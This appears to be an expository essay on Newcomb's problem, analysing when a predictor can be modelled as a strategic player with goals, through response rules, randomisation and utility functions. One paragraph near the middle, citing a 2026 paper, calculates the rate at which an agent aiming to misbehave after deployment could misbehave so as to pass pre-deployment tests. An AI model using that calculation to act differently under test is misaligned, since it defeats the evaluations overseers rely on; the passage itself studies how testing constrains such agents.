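# When the predictor in a Newcomb-like problem can be treated as a strategic player

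## Predictors, leader-follower games and the question of the predictor's goals

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which the outcome depends on both someone's choice and a prediction of that choice. The agent makes the choice, and the predictor forms the prediction and acts on it. Philosophers have argued about these problems for more than half a century, mostly about what the agent should do. Game theorists tend to recognise a familiar structure in which one party settles on a course of action and another observes it and reacts. This suggests rewriting the problem as a two-player game and solving it with the usual tools. That is sometimes sound, but sometimes it requires assigning the predictor goals that could not have produced its behaviour, and the solution can then be badly wrong.

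### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Nozick described it again in 1974, in a long letter that fills most of Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds K = $1,000, and the opaque box holds either M = $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. In Nozick's version, it also left the box empty if it expected the agent to decide by some random event. The agent knows all of this except the prediction, and nobody can change the contents now.

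The argument for one-boxing compares expected payoffs. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. A one-boxer then expects R × M. A two-boxer always gets K but gets M only if the predictor is wrong, and so expects K + (1 − R) × M. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates these payoffs for R = 0.9 as $900,000 and $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R is above 0.5005, so on this reasoning the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

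The argument for two-boxing does not depend on probabilities. The opaque box already either contains the million or is empty. If it contains the million, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates one-boxing.

The two camps disagree about whether a correlation should count when the choice does not cause the thing it correlates with. Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by how probable they are given the act, so it favours taking one box. Causal decision theory weighs them by what the act would bring about, so it favours taking both. Nozick supported the causal side with a parallel case. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of the two died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also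 inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing baseball would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since nothing the son does now alters who his father was, and he challenged one-boxers to explain how their reasoning differs.

One-boxers usually argue that people who reason as they do end up rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports the causal theorists' reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Causal theorists can also concede that an agent who expects to face the problem may do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though the act of one-boxing remains irrational. A disposition that the agent acquires before the prediction and that the predictor can detect is close to what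 game theorists call a commitment.

Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's column with a solution to Newcomb's problem, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both; the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Neal, writing 57 years after Nozick's paper, still finds no consensus. He thinks two-boxing is right against any predictor that relies on statistical patterns in people's backgrounds. He favours one-boxing if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail, arguing that the agent then cannot tell whether it is the real chooser or the simulation.

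### A rule without goals

Nozick did not say what the predictor gains, beyond suggesting that we imagine it as a graduate student from another planet, "checking a theory of terrestrial psychology", or as God. His two payoff tables have entries only for the agent. The predictor therefore enters the problem as a response rule, a function from what the agent does (or what the predictor expects the agent to do) to what the predictor does. It fills the box if it expects one-boxing and leaves it empty if it expects two-boxing.

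The argument for one-boxing requires knowing only how accurate the predictor is, and the argument for two-boxing requires knowing only that the contents of the boxes are fixed, so neither depends on the predictor's goals. Neal lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem and mentions the predictor's finances only to exclude agents who care about them. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) observe that in the Newcomb literature "the predictor is generally not strategic", meaning that writers treat its behaviour as fixed, for instance by assuming that it always simulates the agent and best-responds to what it sees.

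"Best-responding" is already a term from game theory, though, and it presupposes that the predictor prefers some outcomes to others.

### The vocabulary of games

Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define a player as an agent who makes decisions in a game. Each player assigns every outcome a number, called a payoff or utility, that measures how much the player likes it. A game with a single player is just a decision problem.

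A policy is the set of probabilities with which a player takes each of its actions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy is fully described by x, the probability of one-boxing. Given a policy for each player, a player's expected utility is the average of its payoffs over all combinations of actions, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is a policy that maximizes a player's expected utility given the other player's policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

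A leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game, has an order of play. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) gives the standard form. The leader commits to a policy, a probability xᵢ for each action i. The follower sees the policy, though not yet the action that will come of it, and for each of its own options j works out

V(x, j) = Σᵢ xᵢ Cᵢⱼ,

where Cᵢⱼ is the follower's payoff when the leader takes action i and the follower takes option j. It then picks the j with the highest V. A leader who knows the numbers C can foresee the reaction to every policy, and commits to the policy whose foreseen reaction suits it best.

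In a leader-follower game, one derives the follower's response rule from its payoffs. Newcomb's problem stipulates the predictor's rule without giving its payoffs, so anyone who rewrites the problem as a game has to work backwards to find payoffs that would produce that rule.

### One table, played two ways

The simplest guess is that the predictor wants to be right, so it gets a payoff of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Each cell below lists the agent's payoff in dollars, followed by the predictor's payoff.

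| | Predictor fills the box (expects one-boxing) | Predictor leaves it empty (expects two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | 1,000,000; 1 | 0; 0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | 1,001,000; 0 | 1,000; 1 |

Suppose first that the agent and the predictor choose simultaneously. Two-boxing pays the agent $1,000 more whatever the predictor does, so the agent two-boxes in any equilibrium. The predictor's best response is to leave the box empty. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and the agent gets $1,000.

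Turocy and von Stengel give a commercial example with the same structure. An internet provider chooses between high and low quality, and a customer chooses whether to sign up. Low quality is cheaper to provide whatever the customer does, so the customer expects it and doesn't sign up. Both get a payoff of 1, whereas high quality and a signed contract would have given them 2 each. The one difference in Newcomb's table is that only the agent loses by the bad outcome, because the predictor scores 1 for any correct prediction and so has no stake in the box being full.

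When the agent leads, it commits to an action, and the predictor sees the commitment before deciding whether to fill the box. If the agent has committed to one-boxing, the predictor scores 1 for filling the box and 0 for leaving it empty, so it fills it. If the agent has committed to two-boxing, the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent is therefore choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so it one-boxes. The $1,001,000 outcome that made two-boxing look attractive is still in the payoff table, but no commitment leads to it.

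The result is much the same if the predictor sees only the probability x. The predictor then scores x on average by filling the box and 1 − x by leaving it empty, so it fills the box whenever x is above one half. The agent can lower x towards one half and collect the clear box some of the time, with the opaque box still full.

So the two versions have the same payoffs, and the order of play determines whether the box is empty or full. Robert Heppe, a reader of Gardner's column, had already made the connection when he wrote in that the problem is "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". Nozick replied that anyone who says this should explain why the original feels so much less clear than the open version.

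Wolpert and Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2010) that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. The one-boxer treats the probability of each prediction given each choice as fixed and picks the choice, while the two-boxer treats the prediction and the choice as independent. These assumptions are incompatible, so a story that suggests both will look like a paradox. They add that conventional game theory can express the one-boxer's version only as a two-stage game in which the agent moves and the predictor observes the move, which contradicts Newcomb's stipulation that the predictor acts first.

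Neal seems right to object that treating the prediction and the choice as independent ignores the predictor's skill, which is the point of the problem. A two-boxer can accept that predictions and choices are correlated and deny only that the choice causes the prediction. Nozick's two-boxers expected to go home with $1,000, and in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game the prediction is correct. The conflict over timing is harder to dismiss, because anyone who treats the agent as a leader assumes that reliable foresight can substitute for moving second.

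### What a player adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes acting on a passive world from acting on one that tries to anticipate the action, using the example of a river crossing. One bridge is safe, one is exposed to falling rocks, and one has cobras. A traveller who watches for a while might put the risk of death at 10% for the rocks and 20% for the cobras, and can choose using these estimates because neither hazard responds to his plans. If he is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, these estimates are no longer enough. Where the pursuer waits depends on where she expects him to cross, which depends on what he expects of her.

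Newcomb's predictor sits awkwardly between the rocks and the pursuer. It anticipates the agent, as she does. But its rule stays the same whatever anyone thinks of it, and in that respect it is more like the cliff. An agent who knows such a rule can treat it as a feature of the landscape. Write r(x) for the probability that the predictor fills the box when the agent's policy is x. The agent's expected payoff is

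V(x) = r(x) × M + (1 − x) × K,

because the million, if it is there, goes to the agent either way, and the thousand comes only with two-boxing. All that remains is to find the x that makes V largest. Why the predictor follows r does not enter into it.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues build a framework for environments in which rewards depend directly on the learner's policy as well as on its actions. They do not assume that anyone in the environment responds rationally, and they note that some of these environments "cannot comfortably be modelled as games". Their motivating case is a self-driving car with a reputation for caution. Other drivers learn that it always gives way and start cutting it off, and they may do so for good reasons or bad ones. An engineer who has measured how often timid cars get cut off can choose a driving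 style without knowing whether the other drivers' reasons are good.

An agent that knows the rule may still fail to maximise its payoff. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner which estimates the value of each action separately can settle only on policies whose actions are optimal given that policy. In Newcomb's problem the only such policy is two-boxing, because taking the second box adds $1,000 for any fixed x. The learner has to compare whole policies instead, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result as a reason to build agents that do. This difficulty comes from how the agent learns, so a theory of the predictor's motives would not remove it.

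The predictor's goals start to matter when the agent cannot work out the predictor's rule from past cases. Suppose the agent has only seen the predictor deal with people who were certain to one-box or certain to two-box, and wants to know how it will respond to a policy of x = 0.6. Those cases do not settle the question, but if the agent assumes that the predictor scores 1 for being right, it can infer that the predictor will fill the box.

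The predictor's goals matter again when the payoffs change. If the predictor loses half a point whenever it fills the box, filling scores x − 0.5 on average and leaving it empty scores 1 − x. A predictor with goals then fills the box only when x is above three quarters, rather than above one half. A machine programmed to fill the box when x is above one half keeps using that threshold. Goals also matter when the predictor has new options. Wolpert and Benford point out that treating the story as a game raises the question of what happens if the predictor can choose how accurate to be. In the games that Kovařík and colleagues study, a predictor whose payoff falls each time it looks at the agent may look only some of the time. A predictor that can adapt in these ways is much more like the pursuer than the cliff, and an agent who relies on its past behaviour may misjudge what it will do next.

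### Which rules could come from a player

Not every set of goals for the predictor generates Newcomb's rule. Wolpert and Benford report that much of the literature casts Newcomb's problem as a game, for example by making the predictor an antagonist whose utility is the negative of the agent's. (Kovařík and colleagues observe that the predictor is generally not strategic, which seems to conflict with this report. Presumably the two groups were looking at different parts of a large literature.) But a pure antagonist would never put money in the box. Whatever the agent does, a full box gives it an extra million dollars, so the antagonist's best response is always to leave the box empty. An agent who reasoned from those goals would two-box and expect no more than $1,000.

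A less obvious mismatch arises in Bell and colleagues' version of the problem, where the predictor fills the box with probability r(x) = x, with x being the agent's probability of taking one box. If the agent is certain to take one box or certain to take both, this predictor behaves exactly like the one in the table above. At intermediate probabilities, the two differ. When x = 0.8, a predictor that cared only about accuracy would always fill the box and be right 80% of the time. It would not follow Bell and colleagues' rule, because filling the box 80% of the time makes the predictor right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

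An agent who wrongly assumes that the predictor cares only about accuracy lowers its probability of one-boxing to x = 0.51, expecting a full box and an average of $1,000,490. But the box is full only 51% of the time, so the average is $510,490. Always one-boxing would have brought $1,000,000, so the agent loses nearly half the money by attributing a goal to a predictor that only follows a rule. A different utility function might fit that rule, but whether one can always be found is disputed.

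The general questions are which response rules could come from a player with goals, and what goes wrong when an agent wrongly treats a predictor as such a player. For a particular problem, one can work towards an answer in six steps. The first three are to write down what the predictor responds to, test whether a utility function fits its response rule, and decide who commits and who responds. The last three are to allow for errors and the resources prediction takes, check how hard the predictor optimises, and check which hypotheses about the agent the predictor can consider.

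## Step 1: write down what the predictor responds to

A response rule needs to specify what the predictor learns about an agent who randomizes, which the usual statement of Newcomb's problem leaves out. The predictor has only one thing to foresee if the agent is certain to take one box or certain to take both, but if the agent means to toss a coin, it is unclear what a good prediction would be. The forum post *How to formalize predictors* lists three possibilities. The predictor might learn that the agent has even odds of one-boxing. It might learn "one-boxing" or "two-boxing" from its own random draw, which has the same odds as the agent's coin but is independent of it. Or it might learn how the agent's coin will actually land.

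### Three inputs

A predictor reads the policy if it learns x, the probability that the agent takes one box. Its response rule r(x), the probability that it fills the box, can then be any function of x. A predictor samples the policy if it makes its own random draw from it. If it simply acts on that draw, r(x) = x. A predictor foresees the action if it learns the result of the agent's own draw, and it fills the box exactly when the agent will take one box.

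These inputs require the predictor to have different powers. One commenter on the post imagines a mind reader who can predict only the agent's mind, and so knows only the odds before the coin is tossed. A Laplacean demon, who can also track the agent's hand and the air currents, foresees how the coin lands. If the coin has quantum randomness, even the demon can only sample from the possible outcomes. A demiurge who has watched the universe run to its end and is now replaying it foresees everything.

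Whether a choice counts as random also depends on the predictor. Neal describes an agent who decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The agent doesn't know the sum in advance, so for them this works like a coin toss, but a predictor that simulates their thoughts will do the same addition.

What the predictor responds to can change the answer a lot, and Death in Damascus shows this more clearly than Newcomb's problem does. Bell and colleagues take the puzzle from the philosophers Gibbard and Harper. Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and has already used that prediction to decide which city to visit tomorrow. If they meet, the agent dies. The table assumes that a predictor who reads the policy predicts the more likely action.

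| Predictor's input | When it fills the box | Agent's average in Newcomb's problem at x = 0.8 | Best chance of escaping Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | Whenever x is above one half | $1,000,200 | 1/2 |
| One sample | With probability x | $800,200 | 1/2 |
| The action itself | When the agent will in fact one-box | $800,200 | 0 |

Sampling and foresight give the agent the same average payoff in Newcomb's problem. A full box is worth a million whichever action the agent takes, so only the overall chance of a full box matters. In Death in Damascus, the agent needs its action to differ from the prediction. Tossing a coin achieves this half the time against a predictor that samples, and never against one that foresees the toss.

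A predictor's stated accuracy does not determine what input it has. Neal supposes that half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot predict how each person's randomization will turn out. It predicts each person's more likely action, so it is right 80% of the time, both for those who one-box and for those who two-box. Someone who has settled on x = 0.8 can work out that the box is full, and averages $1,000,200. If they had taken "80% accurate" to mean an 80% chance of a correct prediction whichever action they took, they would have expected $680,200.

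The input also affects which goals look plausible for the predictor. The rule r(x) = x does not suit a predictor that knows x and cares only about accuracy. But a predictor that has seen only one sample, and has no other reason to favor either prediction, can do no better than to predict the action it saw, so it fills the box with probability x.

People who treat Newcomb-like problems as games make different assumptions about what the predictor responds to. Nicolas Macé, in a forum comment, describes a perfect predictor as a follower who observes the agent's action and best-responds to it. In the standard game, the follower sees only the leader's policy. If it sees the action instead, a randomising leader gets only an average of what its separate actions would bring, so it gains nothing from randomising. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor of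 this sort, with some fixed accuracy, and that an ordinary decision model can then handle them. Each action has its own expected payoff, which already accounts for the predictor's response.

### Replacing the predictor with a second choice

*How to formalize predictors* favors sampling because a predictor that foresees the action has to "work too hard", anticipating every source of randomness the agent might use. A commenter jokes about the predictor's workload but is at least somewhat convinced by the practical point that it is easy to build agents that can't be predicted this way when they don't want to be.

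A problem with a sampling predictor can also be modeled as a game with only one player. Suppose the agent chooses twice, once inside the prediction and once for real, and both choices belong to one information set. An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart and in which it must therefore follow the same policy. The choice inside the prediction fills the box with probability x, and the real choice adds the thousand with probability 1 − x. The average payoff is x × M + (1 − x) × K, the same as with a sampling predictor.

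Games like this have imperfect recall, meaning that a player may lack information it had earlier. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) includes among them the case of one agent that exists in several copies, where no copy knows what another has just learned. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), a lone agent with imperfect recall may have to randomise, whereas one with perfect recall never has a strict reason to. In Death in Damascus, for example, the agent wants its real choice to differ from the choice inside the prediction, but both follow the same policy, so they can differ only if that policy randomises.

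A sampling predictor need not be a player. According to the post, one can treat "Alice chooses a box and Bob predicts" as a game between Alice and Bob, or as a game for Alice alone in which Bob is represented only by the structure of the game tree.

### A rule with no best policy

The author's main complaint about reading the policy is that some rules then leave the agent with no best choice. Suppose the predictor fills the box unless two-boxing is certain, so that r(x) = 1 for every x above 0 and r(0) = 0. The agent's expected payoff is then

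V(x) = 1,001,000 − 1,000x for x > 0, and V(0) = 1,000.

An agent that one-boxes one time in a hundred gets $1,000,990 on average, and one that does so one time in a thousand gets $1,000,999. The average payoff keeps rising towards $1,001,000 as x, the probability of one-boxing, falls towards 0. No policy reaches that amount, because an agent with x = 0 gets $1,000.

One commenter is unmoved. A decision theory only has to rank the options, they argue, and can accept that some problems have no top option. For the agent that seems right: by one-boxing once in 100,000 times it gives up a single cent. It is more awkward for someone who wants to solve the problem as a leader-follower game, because the solution is the leader's best commitment and here there isn't one. (Step 2 traces the gap to tie-breaking.)

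A best policy can exist even when the rule has a jump. Nozick's predictor, which leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, has r(x) = 1 at x = 1 and r(x) = 0 everywhere else. The best policy is then x = 1.

The rule that fills the box unless two-boxing is certain also requires infinite precision, because the predictor must distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of one-boxing from none. The post's author suggests in the comments that repeated sampling would give the predictor nearly the same knowledge without infinite precision. Suppose the predictor draws n samples and fills the box if at least one of them is one-boxing. Then r(x) = 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ, which has no jump, and a best policy exists for every n. The best policy is x = 1 with one sample, about 0.64 with ten, about 0.11 with a hundred and about 0.014 with a thousand. As n grows, the predictor's knowledge improves and the best x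 approaches zero. A best policy fails to exist only when that knowledge is perfect.

Neal also finds that an agent may do best to randomise if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, though the gain can be tiny. Against a predictor that draws three samples and follows the majority, the best policy is to two-box about one time in 6,000, which earns an average of eight cents more than always one-boxing.

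*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) has a version with higher stakes, in which a simulator tests an agent up to n times and deploys it only if it behaves as intended in every test. An agent that misbehaves with probability b passes n tests with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, so one that misbehaves 10% of the time passes 20 tests only 12% of the time. If the agent cares only about misbehaving after deployment, it does best by setting b = 1/(n + 1), or about 5% for 20 tests. The tests therefore restrain even an agent with bad aims, as long as it cannot tell a test from deployment.

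### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues give a general format for writing such rules down. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the next state, a reward function R and a discount factor for future rewards. In the ordinary model, T depends on the current state and action, and R depends on these and the next state. In a Newcomblike decision process, both also depend on the policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Two agents can therefore take the same action in the same state and get different results because they had different probabilities of taking it.

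Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. The opaque box holds 10 with probability x, and the clear box holds 5. The agent's average payoff is 10x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 5x, which is highest at x = 1.

A best policy always exists if T and R are continuous in the policy, but may not exist if they have jumps. The authors expect continuity in many realistic cases. A predictor may be unable to extract exact probabilities even from an agent's source code, but it can always estimate them by sampling, and its response then varies smoothly with the policy.

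The format records the predictor's rule but not its mechanism. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a predictor of accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with a probability that simplifies to αx + (1 − α)(1 − x). A predictor that draws one sample and misreads it with probability 1 − α would follow the same rule. The two predictors are interchangeable for an agent choosing x, but quite different for someone asking what the predictor is trying to do.

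The cautious self-driving cars show why some of these processes do not fit the form of a game. We could treat the car company as the leader and the human drivers as followers, but then the drivers would have to choose best responses. Bell and colleagues suggest that most drivers do not reason rationally about rare disasters such as crashes, and that they rely on a simplified picture of how the car drives even when a more detailed one is available. The simplified picture seems the smaller obstacle, because a follower who sees the leader imperfectly can still choose the best response to what they see. But if the drivers' responses do not serve their own goals, they are not best responses even to the simplified picture, so the drivers cannot be treated as followers.

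### Rules that depend on more than the policy

In both Newcomblike decision processes and leader-follower games, others respond only to the agent's policy, so neither can represent a predictor that treats two agents with the same policy differently because of something else about them.

Neal describes a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in diet, religion, reading and perhaps in how they tend to approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor might be using church membership lists or bowling scores. One of his numerical examples shows how accurate such a method can be. Suppose 80% of people belong to a large group in which 5% would one-box, and the rest belong to a small group in which 55% would. A predictor that knows only a person's group always fills the box for the small group and fills it with probability 0.139 for the large one. This makes it right about 77% of the time for both one-boxers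 and two-boxers.

With that accuracy, the expected payoff in the usual argument for one-boxing is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing. But a member of the large group has a 13.9% chance of a full box whatever they decide, so they average $139,000 by one-boxing and $140,000 by two-boxing. A member of the small group gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,001,000 by two-boxing. For each person, the response rule is flat in x. An agent that treated itself as the leader and committed to one-boxing to get the box filled would lose $1,000.

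Not everyone accepts that this settles what to do. Neal discusses a story by the philosopher John Pollock in which the predictor bases its prediction on a gene, and people can pay $500 to learn which variant they have. Pollock argues that since they would two-box after either result, they should two-box now and keep the $500. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, replies that the choice stops being a symptom of what is in the box once they have taken the test. Even if Ahmed is right, the leader-follower game is the wrong model, because it assumes that a different policy would have led to a different response, and the agent's policy does not alter its genes. One can model the gene as a chance event at the start of the game, but then the predictor responds to that event and not to the agent.

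A predictor may also respond to the agent's decision theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another forum post, starts from what it calls fair problems, in which the predictor can simulate the agent's actions but has no information about the agent's decision theory. A comment in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* explains the worry about unfair problems, which is that for any theory, one can invent a predictor that murders its adherents and rewards everyone else. Such a predictor could murder one agent and reward another even if both were certain to one-box, so that x was 1 for both.

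The predictor responds only to x if it would respond the same way to any two agents with the same x. What it inspects is a poor guide to this, because it might read an agent's entire source code and use it only to work out x. A game over policies can still represent such a predictor.

### From crude predictors to exact ones

Real predictors often mix these inputs. A good judge of character can tell something about how a person will decide and a good deal about their background. Suppose the chance of a full box is r(x) = c + s × x, where c reflects fixed traits and s is how much that chance rises between certain two-boxing and certain one-boxing. The agent's payoff then changes with x at the rate s × M − K. With the standard payoffs, one-boxing is better whenever s is above 0.001.

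Writing down the response rule helps with an objection that the philosopher William MacAskill raises in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, including inside a predictor's simulation. MacAskill objects that this produces "implausible discontinuities", because a slight increase in a predictor's sophistication can flip the advice from two boxes to one. The flip comes at s = 0.001, where the two choices are worth exactly the same. At s = 0.0011 one-boxing is ahead by $100 on average, and at s = 0.0009 two-boxing is ahead by the same amount, so the advice flips where the choice makes little difference to the average payoff. This answers only part of the objection, since we still have to say when a crude predictor's s is above zero, and we can't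 tell that from its accuracy. Neal's group-based predictor, for example, is right 77% of the time with s = 0.

Neal thinks predicting people with near-perfect accuracy would require simulating their thoughts in detail, along with the room they sit in, since a pencil lead that breaks in the middle of a calculation might change the decision. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, but the predictor can duplicate a program on an ordinary digital computer and run the duplicate ahead of time in an identical artificial environment. The predictor foresees the action if it also copies the program's source of pseudo-random numbers, but if it draws fresh numbers, it gets only a sample of what the program might do.

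More simulation does not always favour one-boxing, because an agent that could tell whether it was inside the simulation would one-box there, two-box in reality, and collect $1,001,000. The simulation and the real choice would then be in separate information sets, so a single number x could not describe the agent's policy.

### Situations that may never arise

The same thing happens whenever the agent sees something before it chooses. If both boxes are transparent, the agent knows whether the million is there, so a policy has to specify what it does on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. The predictor must also choose which of these decisions to sample, and the story usually doesn't specify which. In *How to formalize predictors*, it samples the agent's decision on seeing both boxes filled, but it could equally sample the other. The table gives the agent's winnings for each deterministic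 policy.

| On seeing a full box / an empty box, the agent takes | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One / one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One / both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both / one | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Both / both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that takes both boxes when it sees the million, and only one when it doesn't, gets either the worst outcome or the best one, depending on which question the predictor asks. If the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box, it learns that the agent would take both and leaves the box empty. The agent then sees the empty box, takes only that one and gets nothing. Neal calls transparent-box problems "not entirely coherent" partly because no prediction of such an agent's actual choice can be correct. Specifying the question removes the incoherence, but the correct answer may then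 differ from what the agent actually does. Here the predictor was right that the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one, but the agent saw an empty one and took only that.

Whether the agent should still follow the best policy after seeing the million is a separate question. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who takes just one ends up rich. He is judging the choice after the agent has seen the boxes, while the table compares policies before the agent has seen anything. Writing down a response rule requires only the policies, including the parts the agent will never act on.

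*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), makes the same point with a puzzle that has no predictor. A thousand identical agents can each pay $1 to volunteer, and if anyone does, every non-volunteer gets $1 million. Each agent knows its own serial number. "Volunteer if your number is 1" is a good shared policy, but agent 7 can follow it only if its policy also covers the case where its number is 1, which it will never face. Newcomblike decision processes allow this because π specifies what the agent does in every state, including states it never reaches.

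### Questions to settle before Step 2

- Would the predictor ever treat two agents with the same policy differently? If so, hold the trait it goes by fixed and see whether its response still varies with the policy.
- If the agent tosses a coin, does the predictor know the odds, a draw of its own, or the result?
- If it samples, how many samples does it take, and how does it get from them to a response?
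- Which situation is it asking about, and can the agent tell that situation from the real one?
- Does the story fix a response for every policy, or only for agents who are certain what they will do?

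## Step 2: test whether a utility function fits the rule

The next step is to check whether a player with goals could be following the response rule from Step 1. People disagree about whether a rule can ever fail this test. When Nicolas Macé described the perfect predictor as a follower, another commenter asked what the predictor's utility function was and whether it had to have one. Macé conceded that a predictor's behaviour might not be compatible with maximising utility under any beliefs, but guessed that game theory would often be usable anyway. In a 2026 post, a decision theorist who defends a pragmatic version of functional decision theory took the opposite view of predictors that act on what the agent would do in some situation, whether or not it arises. The theorist argued that such a predictor is just another player, and that we can always rewrite it as a utility maximiser without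 changing its behaviour.

Each of them is right about some predictors, depending on what the predictor reads and what we let its utility depend on. If the predictor reads a single predicted action, any deterministic rule has a utility function that fits it. If it reads probabilities and its utility depends only on its own response and the agent's action, many rules have no utility function of interest that fits them. If its utility may also depend on the probabilities themselves, every deterministic rule has a utility function that fits it, so calling the predictor a utility maximiser tells us nothing about which of these rules it follows.

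The phrase "nothing of interest" is needed because total indifference fits every rule. If a predictor is indifferent between all its responses, whatever the agent does, then every response is a best response, so it can follow any rule. The test is therefore informative only if total indifference is excluded.

### One predicted action

Suppose the predictor foresees one action and has a fixed response to it. If its utility is 1 for making that response and 0 for making any other, following the rule is its only best response. This works for any number of actions and any such rule, including the reverse of Newcomb's, which fills the box for two-boxers and leaves it empty for one-boxers.

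The 2026 post illustrates its claim with a puzzle called Bomb. The agent can go Right, which costs $100 and is always safe, or Left, which is free but may contain a bomb. The predictor plants the bomb in Left if it expects the agent to go Right. The post turns this into extortion by a hacker, who encrypts a company's data if he expects the company to pay $100 and leaves it alone if he expects a refusal. The post adds only that hacking a company that refuses wastes the hacker's effort and attracts police attention, which gives him a reason to follow the rule.

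The rule doesn't determine how strong that reason is, though. A hacker who gains 100 from a payer and loses 50 on a refuser will attack any company that is more than one third likely to pay. If a refusal costs the hacker 300 instead, the company has to be more than three quarters likely to pay. Both hackers attack a company that is certain to pay and spare one that is certain to refuse. But only the first would attack a company that plans to pay half the time, so that company would like to know which hacker it faces. The recipe of ones and zeros can't help, because it puts the threshold at one half for both.

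With transparent boxes, the predicted action may never take place. Suppose the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The goal of predicting the agent's actual choice correctly can't explain this rule, because Step 1's contrary agent, who takes both boxes only on seeing a full one, makes every such prediction wrong. But the rule is optimal for a predictor that gets utility 2 if the agent takes only the full box, 1 if the box is empty, and 0 if the agent takes both boxes when the box is full.

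If the predictor instead asks what the agent would do with an empty box, it needs different utilities: 2 for leaving the box empty for a two-boxer, 1 for filling it, and 0 for leaving it empty for a one-boxer. So the post's claim holds here even when utility depends only on what really happens, at least for agents who are certain what they would do in each situation.

The recipe works only if the rule is deterministic. If the predictor fills the box for only 70% of the people it predicts will one-box, it must be indifferent between filling their boxes and leaving them empty.

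### Probabilities

Now suppose the predictor knows x, the probability of one-boxing, and its utility depends on its response and on what the agent then does. Let filling the box be worth F₁ if the agent one-boxes and F₂ if it two-boxes, and let leaving it empty be worth E₁ and E₂. The advantage of filling is

D(x) = x(F₁ − E₁) + (1 − x)(F₂ − E₂).

This is a straight line in x, so it crosses zero at most once unless it is zero everywhere. A predictor with goals of this kind can therefore switch between filling the box and leaving it empty at no more than one value of x.

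Something similar holds for any number of actions and responses. Suppose response j is best at two policies, and consider any mixture of them. Each response's score at the mixture is the same mixture of its scores at the two policies, so j is still best. The policies that lead to a given response must therefore form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. *Best Response Games on Regular Graphs* (2013) contains a short proof along these lines.

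Economists and statisticians study the same problem as property elicitation, in which someone wants an expert to answer a question about an uncertain event and looks for a payment scheme that makes the honest answer the most profitable. The predictor corresponds to the expert, the agent's policy to the expert's belief, the agent's action to the event, the predictor's response to the answer, and the predictor's utility to the payment. A utility function therefore fits the rule exactly when such a payment scheme exists. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) derives the convexity condition in this setting. Earlier writers had used the condition to show that no payment scheme gets an expert to report a variance honestly.

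Threshold rules pass the test. Suppose the predictor fills the box if x ≥ t. Give it 1 − t for filling the box for a one-boxer, −t for filling it for a two-boxer, and 0 for leaving it empty. Filling then scores

x(1 − t) − (1 − x)t = x − t,

which is at least zero exactly when x ≥ t. With t = 0.9, the predictor gains 0.1 from a correct fill and loses 0.9 from a wrong one, so it wants to be very sure. The agent's best policy is x = 0.9, which keeps the box full and collects the thousand one time in ten, for an average of $1,000,100. Below 0.9 the box is empty and the agent gets at most $1,000.

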